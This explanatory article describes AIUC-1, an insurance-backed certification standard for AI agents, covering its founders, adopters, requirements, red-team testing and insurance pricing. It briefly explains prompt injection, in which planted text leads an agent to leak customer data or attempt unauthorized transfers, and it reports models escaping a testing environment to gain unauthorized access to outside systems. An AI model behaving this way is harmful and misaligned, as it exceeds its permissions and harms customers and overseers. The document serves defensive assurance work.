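# AIUC-1: an insurance-backed certification standard for AI agents

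## What is AIUC-1, and who is behind it?

AIUC-1 is a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, launched it in July 2025. A company that sells or runs an agent can submit it to an audit and to staged attacks, earn a certificate that lasts one year, and buy insurance whose price depends partly on the results. No law requires this. Most public information about the scheme comes from AIUC itself or from firms that sell services around it.

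An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as calling software tools or moving data, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents now browse the web, write and run code, and make purchasing decisions inside companies, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from Schellman, an auditing firm that checks companies against the standard.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer its customers' questions. The agent will read account records, look up the bank's policies and perhaps issue refunds. Several vendors offer such agents and promise they are safe, but the bank has few ways to check. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration can still hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, when a real customer asks about a fee. An attacker can also plant text in what the agent reads to make it follow their instructions, for instance to hand over another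 customer's data. This is called prompt injection. Somebody has to pay for the resulting losses, but the vendor's contract may cap what it owes, and the bank's existing insurance may not mention AI. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a video from Orrick, a law firm that worked on the standard, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that once AI companies offer to do the work for a customer, "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility."

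Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC said at its launch that businesses feel pressure to deploy AI but do not know which tools to trust or who will answer for a failure. AIUC has an obvious interest in describing buyers as worried, and the evidence on actual losses is weaker than it looks. Chang, Anderson and colleagues, in a post on Cisco's blog that two of AIUC's founders co-wrote, cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. That figure covers AI failures in general, not agents specifically, and the founders who quoted it have insurance to sell. Individual incidents are better evidence that the worry is justified. CFO Dive reports that in July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had escaped a testing environment and gained unauthorized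 access to outside organizations' systems. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models were behind a cyber incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AIUC's answer combines a certification standard with an insurance policy. A certification standard is a published list of requirements; an outside party checks a company against the list and vouches for the result in writing. Business software already has something close to this in SOC 2, a report by an independent accountant on how a service company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess the controls over an organization's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A bank buying cloud software can ask for the vendor's SOC 2 report before it signs. An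 insurance policy is a contract under which an insurer takes a fixed payment and agrees to cover specified losses.

SOC 2 and ISO 42001, the main international standard for AI management, were not written to determine whether a particular agent will misbehave. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, ISO 42001 governs how an organization manages AI but does not measure whether a given agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they do not.

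### The founders and their backers

*Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile by Emergence, one of the startup's investors, dates the company to 2024. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in a database of private investments, lists its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter.

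The three founders came from AI, insurance and the testing of AI models. Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire, according to Fortune's launch report, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford (Cosmos Institute, *What Will You Build For*) and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with severe risks from AI (Reinsurance News). Rajiv Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work in the global insurance sector, and then chief operating officer of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before deployment. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business; underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. AIUC's press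 releases describe the company as founded by "experts from Anthropic", but Goldman lists only Kvist as having worked there.

AIUC launched publicly on July 23, 2025, with $15 million in seed funding. NFDG, the fund of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, led the round. The other investors included Emergence, the investment firm Terrain, Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Preqin puts AIUC's value after the deal at about $57 million, which would give the seed investors roughly a quarter of the company. Friedman's interest came partly from his time at GitHub, where he had launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Kvist told Goldman that customers were wary of adopting it because of intellectual-property risks. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years, and decided to invest after a 90-minute pitch.

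Part of Kvist's case to Goldman was that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments, so insurance could offer another way to reward caution. AIUC has since made a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system. It recommended shared indicators of exposure to highly autonomous or widely used AI systems, and a common international vocabulary for incidents and near misses.

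*Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found that startup founders, many of whom would be paying for certificates, had mixed reactions at the outset. On September 16, 2026, Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, published an interview with Kvist and reported that AIUC had announced a $40 million Series A, the round that usually follows a seed. The two announced rounds total $55 million.

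### Who helped write it

AIUC publishes the standard. Goldman names three existing sources that it draws on: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute; the European Union's AI Act; and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. AIUC added safeguards specific to agents, written so that an auditor can check them.

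Publicity for AIUC-1 tends to group together the many well-known organizations associated with it. A release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good practice in cloud computing, credits technical contributors from Stanford, MIT, Orrick, MITRE, Google Cloud, Cisco, MongoDB and the Alliance itself. Their roles must have differed, but only a couple are clear.

Cisco's part is the best documented. The networking company has its own framework of AI security risks that sorts attackers' goals and techniques into a numbered taxonomy. Chang and colleagues describe how entries in it map to AIUC-1's requirements, which are the standard's numbered duties. In their example, direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1 in Cisco's taxonomy) maps to B001 (outside testing against adversarial attacks), B002 (detecting hostile input) and B005 (filtering input in real time). Anyone can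 compare the two documents to see which of Cisco's risks lack a matching requirement. Chang and colleagues promised a full mapping later.

Orrick contributed legal work. Goldman says John Bautista, a partner there, helped create the standard. Bautista argued that legal ambiguity delays adoption and that companies need one document to bring the new laws and frameworks together. The standard's use of ATLAS shows MITRE's influence. Chang and colleagues name Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab as a technical contributor but don't say what it did. It is unclear how much of the wording any outside institution drafted.

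LRQA, a British assurance company that has partnered with AIUC, says the standard drew on feedback from more than 100 prospective buyers who manage risk at large enterprises, including security chiefs from Google Cloud and MongoDB. Former security chiefs of both companies were among the seed investors and are probably the same people. This feedback helps show what evidence a large customer would accept. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch dangerous agents, because a security chief who needs to approve a purchase and a researcher who studies how agents fail may want different things from a standard.

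AIUC has since organized its buyers into the AIUC-1 Consortium. In February 2026, AIUC and Schellman jointly announced that the consortium included more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. By August the count was more than 250, though it now covered the Fortune 1000. KPMG (2026) announced that it would join when it announced its own certificate. Neither KPMG nor AIUC mentioned any requirement that members demand certificates from their vendors.

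Some of AIUC-1's supporters may have only lent their names. Open Cybersecurity's *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, a page promoting a guide for Latin American companies, lists contributors and consortium members together, without separating those who supplied technical material from those who joined as buyers. The list includes Anthropic's deputy security chief Jason Clinton, Microsoft's Aparna Chennapragada, Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo and MITRE's Christina Liaghati. The page also quotes Phil Venables, formerly security chief of Google Cloud, as saying "We need a SOC 2 for AI agents", which endorses the idea but doesn't show whether he had seen a draft of the standard.

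At least one contributor is also a customer. An anonymous wiki page titled *AIUC-1* lists ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, as both a technical contributor and a certificate holder. ElevenLabs also bought the first policy AIUC sold for an AI agent, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

### Who has adopted it

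Certificates began to appear in numbers in 2026. There seems to be no public count of them. The named holders include software startups, an accounting giant and a maker of finance software:

| Certificate holder | Date | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath | March 2026 | Automates office processes | *AIUC-1* |
| Intercom | 2026 | Sells Fin, a customer-service agent | *AIUC-1* |
| ElevenLabs | 2026 | Makes AI voices and voice agents | *AIUC-1* |
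| Harvey, Cursor, Lovable | By August 2026 | Sell AI tools for lawyers, programmers and app builders | KPMG |
| KPMG | August 2026 | Audits and advises companies | KPMG |

Two more bring the list to nine named companies. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, followed on November 18 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

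Five of the nine certificates came with a claim to be the first in a field: UiPath in enterprise automation, ElevenLabs in voice AI, Fieldguide among audit and advisory platforms, KPMG among the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine among "agentic financial operations" platforms. Since a company certified as late as November 2026 could still be the first in its field, certification has probably reached many fields but few companies in each. A company's name on the list can also suggest more than its certificate covers. KPMG's applies to one platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests, and not to every AI system KPMG uses.

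The number of auditors also grew. On February 3, 2026, Schellman became the first accredited auditor, meaning an outside firm that AIUC has approved to check companies against the standard. Sensiba also lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba itself held provisional accreditation during a witness audit, which is a trial audit under observation, and announced full accreditation on November 4 (Sensiba, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls, which cover a company's governance, policies and processes, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The same page advertises accreditation from three national bodies, but that accreditation covers BSI's certification against ISO 42001, not its work on AIUC-1. Fieldguide holds a certificate and also sells software that auditors can use to carry out AIUC-1 audits.

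The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a public directory in which providers of cloud and AI services document their security and privacy controls. Since June 30, 2026, a company listed there that holds an AIUC-1 certificate can add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to its entry. The Alliance presents this as help in finding trustworthy providers, but it describes no testing of its own. The trustmark therefore makes a certificate easier for buyers to find but doesn't add a second assessment of the agent.

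The partnership with the accountants may matter more. Kvist had compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2 since the day of its launch, and on October 19, 2026, the AICPA, the body behind SOC 2, became a partner. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two are working together on an assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The bank in the example would get evidence about the agent alongside a kind of report its purchasing staff already know how to read. The partnership also connects a startup's standard, fifteen months after its launch, to a profession with its own licensing rules. The AICPA's involvement does not show that certified agents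 cause less harm, and the partners' use of "independent" calls for some caution because AIUC also earns money from insuring the agents it certifies.

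## What must a company do to get its agent certified?

To get an agent certified, a company must meet requirements in six domains, show an outside auditor evidence that it meets them, and let testers attack the agent. Version 2026-01 of the standard has 49 requirements, according to *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a page from LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems. LatticeFlow calls them "controls", but in AIUC-1 that word means the safeguards and pieces of evidence under each requirement.

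### The six domains

Data and privacy has seven requirements in that version, all mandatory according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. A001 requires a company to tell customers how it uses their data, including for training models, and how long it keeps that data. A003 limits an agent to the data its task needs. If a customer asks the bank's agent about a card fee, the agent should not be reading her mortgage file. The anonymous wiki page *AIUC-1* sorts evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party types. A published policy would probably be enough for A001, while A003 requires technical evidence, such as the agent's access settings.

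Security has nine requirements. B001, which Cisco's mapping covers, requires outside testing against adversarial attacks. B006 limits the agent to actions that fit its declared purpose. This helps because a filter will miss some injected instructions. If planted text leads the bank's agent to try to send money abroad, the transfer will fail as long as the agent has no permission to send money. An auditor could check these limits in the agent's configuration and activity logs.

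Safety has twelve requirements, which concern what the agent tells people. C003 covers harmful output, including angry replies, deceptive content and risky advice. C004 covers output outside the agent's job, such as a banking assistant discussing politics. C001 requires the company to write its own list of risky outputs. C012 requires outside testers to check the extra risks on that list, so a risk the company leaves off may not get its own test.

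Reliability has only four requirements. D001 and D002 cover hallucinations, and D003 and D004 cover tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. A false statement about a refund can cost a bank as much as an unauthorized refund, but preventing the false statement requires checking what the agent says, while preventing the unauthorized refund requires limiting what the refund system will accept from the agent.

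Accountability is the largest domain, with fifteen requirements, and much of its evidence is paperwork. E004 requires a named person to answer for each significant change to the system. E001 to E003 require written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations that cover who is in charge and how the company will put things right. E015 requires logs of the agent's actions and outputs, which an investigator would need after an incident.

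The last domain, society, has two requirements. F001 requires safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks, and F002 against catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Only six of the 49 requirements (B001, C010, C011, C012, D002 and D004) mandate outside testing. Companies can meet the others with documents, code, settings and logs, although an outside test will also show whether many of those safeguards work. Neither F001 nor F002 has a matching test requirement. Under LatticeFlow's wording, the company must put safeguards in place and document them. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse than about hallucinated refunds. Much of the protection against such misuse also sits in the underlying model, which the vendor often buys from someone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues,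 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents whose lead author works for AIUC, notes that AIUC-1 has no controls for those upstream providers. The closest requirement, E006, obliges the vendor to vet its suppliers.

### Why the counts differ

Some descriptions give 51 requirements, which was probably the count before AIUC's first-quarter update reduced it to 49. LatticeFlow's list runs to E017 but has no E007 or E014, which would bring its total to 51. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), a software vendor's guide from March, gives the total as 51 but also mentions that AIUC merged two requirements in that update. AIUC has since added A008 and B010, which would bring the total back to 51 if it removed nothing else.

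AIUC-1 has about 130 controls, an average of between two and three per requirement, and roughly half of them are mandatory. Requirement D002 has only one control, D002.1, and applies only to agents that generate text or speech, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of that part of the standard. Two certified companies may therefore have met different sets of requirements because their agents do different things.

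### One requirement in practice: the Air Canada case

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could have a bereavement discount on terms the airline did not offer. He relied on the answer, but the airline refused to pay. A tribunal ruled against Air Canada in 2024. *AI Hallucinations* (2025), a blog post by the software firm NineTwoThree, describes the case as the moment when the risks of generative AI became a serious matter for companies.

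D001, the requirement most directly relevant to such a case, calls for technical safeguards that detect and prevent false output. Trout and colleagues give groundedness filters and citations visible to the user as examples. Before the customer sees a draft answer, a groundedness filter compares it with a source the company trusts. If the chatbot drafts "You can claim the discount after your flight," the filter checks the airline's bereavement policy, finds no support for the sentence, and blocks it or passes the question to a human. A citation would put a link to the policy under the answer, but that helps only customers who follow the link and notice the contradiction.

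The evidence for control D001.1 is "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", according to Prediction Guard, which sells this kind of filter. The airline would show an auditor where the filter sits in its software and what happens to an answer that fails. This would prove that the filter exists but not how often it works, and Prediction Guard itself describes the check as probabilistic. An answer can also match the company's document perfectly and still be wrong because the document is out of date, which no filter of this type can detect.

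D002 requires outside assessors to try to make the agent hallucinate at least every three months. For an airline, they might ask about bereavement fares in fifty different ways, some of them leading ("Your colleague said I could claim this afterwards, right?"), and compare each answer with the policy. Their report must include the categories of risk they tested, their method, their findings, and what the company fixed and when. The company must also keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence.

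Two other requirements would have mattered after the chatbot gave the wrong answer. E015 would have required the airline to keep a log of the conversation, and E003 would have required it to plan in advance for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums, though one passenger's fare may fall below that threshold. A filter tied to the right policy page probably would have caught the wrong answer, but only if the airline had included fare rules among the risks it tested, and few people were worried about chatbots and bereavement fares in 2022.

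### From gap analysis to certificate

Sensiba recommends starting with a gap analysis, in which the company compares what it already does with each requirement. It says that companies with an ISO 42001 certificate have a head start because the two standards overlap on governance and data security. ISO 42001 does not seem to be required, however. Fieldguide already had it when it earned its AIUC-1 certificate, but Cursor was still working towards ISO 42001 when it earned its own.

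Next the company fills the gaps and collects evidence for an accredited auditor to examine. According to Sensiba, the auditor has to review code, configuration and logs from production, the system that customers use. This is stricter than reading policies, because a policy can describe a filter that nobody has switched on.

Evaluators then attack the agent. The most detailed account from a certified company is Moras's *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*. Evaluators ran several thousand scenarios against Cursor's agents over two rounds, using a "representative enterprise configuration", a setup like one that a large customer might use. They checked whether the agents would write insecure code, run unsafe commands or delete data, and included harmless requests as well as hostile ones. The harmless requests matter because an agent that refused everything would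 pass every attack but be useless. Cursor's customers can set their own rules for the agent, so a customer who loosens them is running a configuration the evaluators didn't test.

Between rounds, the company fixes what failed. After it passes, AIUC issues a certificate valid for twelve months. Outside testers must retest the agent at least every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit each year. Quarterly retests are better than a yearly check because a vendor can replace an agent's underlying model in an afternoon. However, an agent could still change and go up to three months without being tested by anyone outside the company.

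Accounts differ on who does the testing. Bramwell (2026), in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, wrote that Schellman conducted the certification, which makes it sound as if the auditor did everything. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser says that AIUC runs the technical evaluations. Moras says that Schellman reviewed Cursor's controls but identifies the people who attacked Cursor's agents only as "evaluators". BSI offers to audit operational controls but does not claim to run the attacks.

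These accounts are consistent if the auditor checks the company's controls and AIUC runs or arranges the attacks, which is probably the usual arrangement. Bramwell's "conducted" would then be loose wording. Under that arrangement, the testers are outsiders to the vendor, as D002 requires, but they may work for AIUC, which wrote the standard and sells the insurance. According to the anonymous wiki, AIUC also issues the certificate, whereas a SOC 2 report comes from the auditing firm.

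### What the testing figures show

AIUC's founders have said that agents fail up to 25 percent of the time on some attacks, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 percent. They put the certification fee at five to six figures. That range is too wide to help a small vendor much unless it knows whether the fee covers the auditor, the test attacks and the quarterly retests.

The failure rates are harder to interpret because the founders don't report how many agents were tested, which attacks were used or how bad the failures were. "Up to" 25 percent describes the worst result, so the typical agent may have done much better. Taken at face value, a 90 percent cut would bring the worst rate down to 2.5 percent of attempts. Attackers can automate their attempts, however. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 2.5 percent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have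 about a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). How much harm a successful attack does then depends on requirements like B006, which limit what a hijacked agent can do.

If the second round reused the attacks from the first, a 90 percent cut may mostly show that the vendor fixed the examples it had seen. Research on AI security has repeatedly found that defences tuned to known attacks fail against attackers who adapt. A new set of attacks, kept secret from the vendor, would test the repairs much better.

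Certified companies have published large test counts but few results. KPMG announced 900-odd tests, and there were several thousand scenarios for Cursor and, according to the anonymous wiki, more than 2,000 for UiPath. These numbers can't be compared, because a "test" in one announcement may be a "scenario" in another, and a thousand variations on one attack may reveal less than fifty different attacks would. KPMG's tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to a comment reported by CFO Dive. That is more useful than a count, but it doesn't rule out minor failures, and it depends on who decided what was minor. Cursor offers its AIUC-1 report, which includes detailed results, through its online trust portal. A buyer should ask for that report before relying on the certificate.

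### What changed in 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The 2026 revisions extended it to voice agents, coding agents, agent identity and the connections between agents and tools. These additions followed companies' adoption of agents that take part in phone calls and write software. A standard written around text chat would not have covered some of the ways these agents fail.

A voice agent can't show a caller a link to the refund policy, as a text chatbot can, so its company has to rely more on catching false statements before the agent speaks them. The hallucination tests under D002 now cover generated speech as well as text.

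Many agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. These connections are a concern because a hostile tool can feed instructions to the agent, and a carelessly configured connection can give the agent more access than it needs. Agent identity means knowing which agent did what and with whose permission. If several agents share one employee's login, nobody can tell from the logs which of them deleted a file. Moras lists tool connections and agent identity among the requirements for coding agents, along with secure code generation and the protection of secrets such as passwords and access keys.

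Trout and colleagues argue that a standard for AI must either change as fast as the technology or stay so abstract that it gives little guidance. AIUC chose the first course, which they concede makes AIUC-1 "something of a moving target". Certificates issued in January and October may rest on different versions of the standard, so buyers comparing two vendors need to check the version and date. Moras says each new evaluation holds Cursor to a higher bar. That will often be true when AIUC adds requirements, but it isn't guaranteed, because updates can also merge requirements, as the first-quarter update did with two.

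### How other standards treat hallucinations

Trout and colleagues use hallucinations as an example to compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives: ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's certification scheme, STAR for AI.

| Standard | What it has on hallucinations | Testing for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No mention; a general duty to define and document how the organization verifies its systems | Required, with no score to reach |
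| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A companion document names the risk ("confabulation") and recommends safeguards | Recommended, with no score to reach |
| STAR for AI | No specific control; a general check on outputs covers them | Required, with no score to reach |
| AIUC-1 | Specific requirements, with technical safeguards such as groundedness filters | Required every quarter, with scores to reach |

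The most important difference is in the right-hand column. Under ISO 42001, an airline that documents and follows a sensible process for testing its chatbot could keep its certificate even if the chatbot is often wrong. Under AIUC-1, the chatbot itself has to pass the tests. Trout and colleagues compare this to checking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. A lenient pass mark would bring AIUC-1 much closer to the others in practice, and the announcements from KPMG and Cursor don't give the mark.

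AIUC employees helped write the comparison, so it calls for some caution. Trout and colleagues disclose that three authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, though the author list shows four people with that affiliation, two of them the founders Kvist and Dattani. They add that the comparison draws only on each standard's published text, and that the other co-authors reviewed it for accuracy but take no position on which standard is better. The factual differences are easy to check, since anyone with the ISO text can search it for the word "hallucination". The authors' interest could matter more in the choice of example. AIUC-1 was written for failures like hallucinations, and it would look weaker in a comparison of how standards treat cloud providers or older kinds of machine learning.

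Trout and colleagues call AIUC-1 more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standards, which apply to almost any AI system and need revision far less often. A company that runs dozens of simple prediction models would get more from ISO 42001. NIST's framework is free to adopt, and Trout and colleagues expect American courts to rely on it more than on ISO 42001 when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. AIUC-1 is more relevant for a vendor with one customer-facing agent and a buyer who wants to know how it behaves. A company can also use AIUC-1 in addition to the others, and its requirements map to both ISO 42001 and NIST's framework.

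## How does the insurance work, and can it make agents safer?

AIUC's founders expect vendors to make their agents safer if safer agents are cheaper to insure. Insurance has had a similar effect on older technologies, usually with help from the law, but cyber insurance has a mixed record.

### The gap in existing policies

Suppose the bank's agent tells thousands of customers the wrong fee and the bank has to compensate them. The bank probably has cyber and professional liability insurance, but those policies may neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. The bank can't be sure it is covered, and its insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026.

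Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, filed optional wording that took effect in January 2026. It lets a carrier, the licensed insurer that issues a policy and pays its claims, exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of carriers' requests to exclude AI damages.

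A filing gives the insurer the option to add the exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, so the figure doesn't mean that 80 percent of businesses have lost their cover. Some insurers instead cap AI payouts below the policy's overall limit, or require customers to disclose how they govern AI as a condition of cover. Under such a condition, a bank with poor oversight of its agent could lose its whole claim, which is much worse than paying a higher premium.

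The exclusions create customers for AIUC, but also for its rivals. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reported in October that Harbor, another San Francisco startup, had raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. In November, Cowbell launched a standalone liability policy for smaller businesses that use agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Cyber insurers are changing their policies too (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

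### Who carries the risk

An insurance carrier, rather than AIUC, pays when an AI agent causes a loss that the policy covers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host had invested in AIUC, Dattani said the company would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of a carrier. AIUC uses the results of the certification tests and audit to set the policy's terms and price, and the carrier issues it.

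Dattani said that AIUC would earn more from the insurance if the carrier's losses were low and much less, or nothing, if they were high. Insurers call this a profit commission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the carrier collects $10 million in premiums, pays $4 million in claims and spends $3 million on running costs. A 20 percent commission on the remaining $3 million would give AIUC $600,000. AIUC would get nothing if claims rose to $7 million, and still nothing if they rose to $70 million, although the carrier would then be $63 million short. The commission gives AIUC a good reason to avoid ordinary losses but a weaker one to worry about enormous ones. Kvist added that carriers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and it would go out of business, but that threat doesn't grow once a loss is large enough to close the company.

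The policy that ElevenLabs bought in February 2026 covers financial losses from hallucinations and leaked data, according to TBPN Digest. ElevenLabs describes it as insurance for AI voice agents "just like any other employee", though it covers only particular kinds of loss. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, and that "leading insurers" are offering it. In their proposal, Trout and colleagues mention Beazley as a cyber insurer with low losses and Lloyd's of London as a market whose underwriters answered a survey, but they don't name either as AIUC's carrier. A customer who plans to rely on the policy should ask ElevenLabs who the carrier is, how much the policy will pay in a year and what it excludes.

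### Pricing without a history of claims

Car insurers can set prices using decades of accident data, but insurers of AI agents have few claims to study, and those claims go out of date quickly. METR, the research nonprofit where Dattani worked, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete, measured mostly on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks become about ten times as long in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Trout and colleagues say claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then the data would describe agents that companies trusted with much smaller jobs. This matters less for a refund agent that does the same work every year, though changing its underlying model could still change how it fails.

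Published loss figures don't fill this gap. Dattani said that large companies were losing around a million dollars and smaller ones thousands or tens of thousands, in losses many of which never reached an insurer. AIUC's analysis, which Trout and colleagues include, found that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The analysis also counts incidents, not dollars, and the worst cases are getting more expensive. The Air Canada dispute was over one fare, while more recent lawsuits are over deaths.

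AIUC's alternative is to use test results in place of claims. Trout and colleagues give this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss: what a failure costs, how often the agent fails each time someone uses it, and how much people use it. The next two adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The loading covers accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces many claims at once. Here is how it might work for the bank's agent, with every number invented and the system term set to 1:

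| Step | Before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Costly failures | 1 in 10,000, or 100 a year | 1 in 20,000, or 50 a year |
| Expected loss at $500 each | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| After a sector factor of 1.2 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| After an accumulation loading of 1.25 | $75,000 | $37,500 |
| Premium with a 25 percent margin | $100,000 | $50,000 |

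Halving the failure rate halves the premium, so the vendor would gain from any fix that costs less than $50,000 a year. But the formula probably makes the discount too large. It halves the charge for accumulation risk too, even though a better filter on the bank's agent doesn't prevent a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. If the carrier kept that charge at $15,000, the second premium would be $60,000.

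The failure rate is the hardest number to find. Trout and colleagues estimate it from tests under normal conditions, and they use red teaming, meaning staged attacks like those in certification, to estimate how bad a failure could get. Dattani said insurers could take both the frequency and the cost of failures from red teaming and put them straight into a pricing model. Using separate tests is better, because an agent that fails 25 percent of the time under one kind of attack may have no losses if nobody attacks it that way.

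Measuring the rate of rare failures also takes many tests. Coverager says certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent passed every one of 5,000 tests drawn at random from its real work, a carrier could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, the bank could still have about 600 costly failures a year, six times as many as the table assumes. Carriers can use tests to distinguish careless vendors from careful ones, but not yet to determine whether the right premium is $50,000 or $100,000.

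Dattani suggested policies that pay a sum agreed in advance, such as $1 million, whenever an agent demonstrably misbehaves in a defined way. This would make payouts simpler because the customer would get its money without a long court case, but the sum might be far from its actual loss.

### The incentive flywheel and its precedents

The founders call their theory an incentive flywheel. Insurers charge less for agents that meet a standard, so vendors improve their agents to get the lower price. Insurers save money when losses fall, so they have a reason to pay for better standards and audits. Dattani argued that they also have a reason to keep the standard sensible, because nobody will buy insurance with pointless requirements and lax requirements lead to claims.

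Kvist's first precedent is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752. It made rules about how far apart houses should be and whether they could stand under large trees, and sent inspectors to check. This fits the theory well, partly because fire spreads, so an insurer that covers much of a street saves on claims from the neighbours when one house becomes safer. But a carrier that insures one bank's agent may not insure any of the other companies' agents that the bank's agent deals with.

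In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Insurers and shops came to expect its mark on products, and electrical codes later required certified products. In 1996 it introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required the device three years later. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Much else changed in American homes over those years, so the device explains only part of the decline, and some of its effect came from the code requiring it. Insurers paid to create Underwriters Laboratories, whereas Kvist says the companies that build agents pay for AIUC-1 certification.

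American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings that buyers can compare for free. Trout and colleagues say the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and they attribute much of this to designs that responded to the ratings. A pass-or-fail certificate gives a vendor less reason to exceed the minimum than a rating does. Trout and colleagues suggest that agents could one day get a composite score.

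Nuclear power is the best precedent for pricing a risk when there is little data. Insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated once every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. Nuclear insurers have also varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. But American law requires nuclear operators to have insurance and makes them liable even for a supplier's mistake, as Kvist pointed out. Nuclear plants are also few enough for engineers to visit, unlike AI agents.

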